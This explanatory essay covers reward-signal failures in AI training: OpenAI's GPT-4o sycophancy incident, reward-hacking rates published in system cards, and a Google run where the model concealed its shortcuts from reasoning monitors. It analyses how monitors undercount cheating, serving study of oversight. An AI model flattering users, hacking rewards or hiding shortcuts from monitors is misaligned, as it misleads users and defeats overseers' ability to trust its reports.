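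OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

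Auditing each signal separately can miss this kind of failure. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response 1 point below a candid one, while the user-rating signal scores it 2 points above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid response scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one scores 0.2 points higher. Separate audits would give the same results in both cases, because neither signal has changed.

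Automated tests of the update's abilities and behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they hadn't specifically reported sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' unease.

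The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

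More user ratings of the same kind might not have helped. If people reward flattery in both the training signal and the A/B test, both contain the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The testers' impressions were vague and came from fewer people, but they were more independent of the training signal. Sycophancy was common enough in the updated model for the company to recognize it within days, but the earlier tests had missed it because they didn't measure it.

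OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and letting concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics are good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it recurs, but catching a problem that no test measures would still depend on testers noticing it and managers taking the testers seriously.

### Published rates of exploitation

Developers now also publish tests for exploitation in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes evaluations of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence that recent models still hack rewards. The problem may be getting smaller. *A model that cheats on low-stakes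 tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

These tests measure how often a finished model exploits certain tasks, not how often its training reward was wrong. A model can have a low rate because its training reward had few errors, because the model never found the errors during training, or because the test tasks offer different opportunities to cheat. Rates from different tasks therefore aren't directly comparable.

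The rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. Suppose a model cheats on 12.5% of tasks and a monitor catches 80% of those cases, so the published rate is 10%. If the next model cheats just as often but the monitor catches only 16% of cases, the published rate falls to 2%.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids much of this problem by planting exploits in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses them. The benchmark also tests whether instructions against cheating stop models from using exploits that the instructions don't mention. Detection is reliable for planted exploits, but the rate at which models use them doesn't estimate the rate for exploits that nobody planted.

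### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Training can make exploitation harder to detect. Many developers monitor the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because models often discuss a shortcut openly before taking it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to this written reasoning.

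Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures on reward hacking over a training run. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

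If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the final 126, so the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have reported a 10% decline in shortcuts, and one that counted suspicious words would have reported a much larger decline.

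Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which supports Google's explanation. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Training a policy can lower an audit's catch rate, as happened when human judges assessed models trained to please them. Hu and colleagues warn that a monitor can stop detecting reward hacking when its verdicts are part of the reward. They propose confining what the model learns from flagged responses to a separate set of parameters and deleting those parameters after training. In small models, this also prevented exploits that the monitor couldn't detect, though they tried only simple monitors.

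### Cases without a denominator

The incidents at OpenAI and Google show that these failures happen, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many comparable training runs there were, including those where nothing went wrong. Developers rarely publish that number.

OpenAI's account allows a rough estimate of the failure rate for one model, GPT-4o, which received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the year after its release. If the April update was one of them and the other four were sound, the failure rate was one in five. With so few updates, the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. The other four may also have had defects that nobody recognized.

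Known cases are also a biased sample, because people can only report problems they notice. Suppose obvious and subtle defects are equally common, and developers notice 90% of the obvious ones but only 5% of the subtle ones. Public reports would then describe 18 obvious defects for every subtle one, even if developers disclosed everything they found. Google could measure the shortcuts its model didn't mention because it could identify them from the solutions. Without such a second measurement, the same change would look like an improvement.
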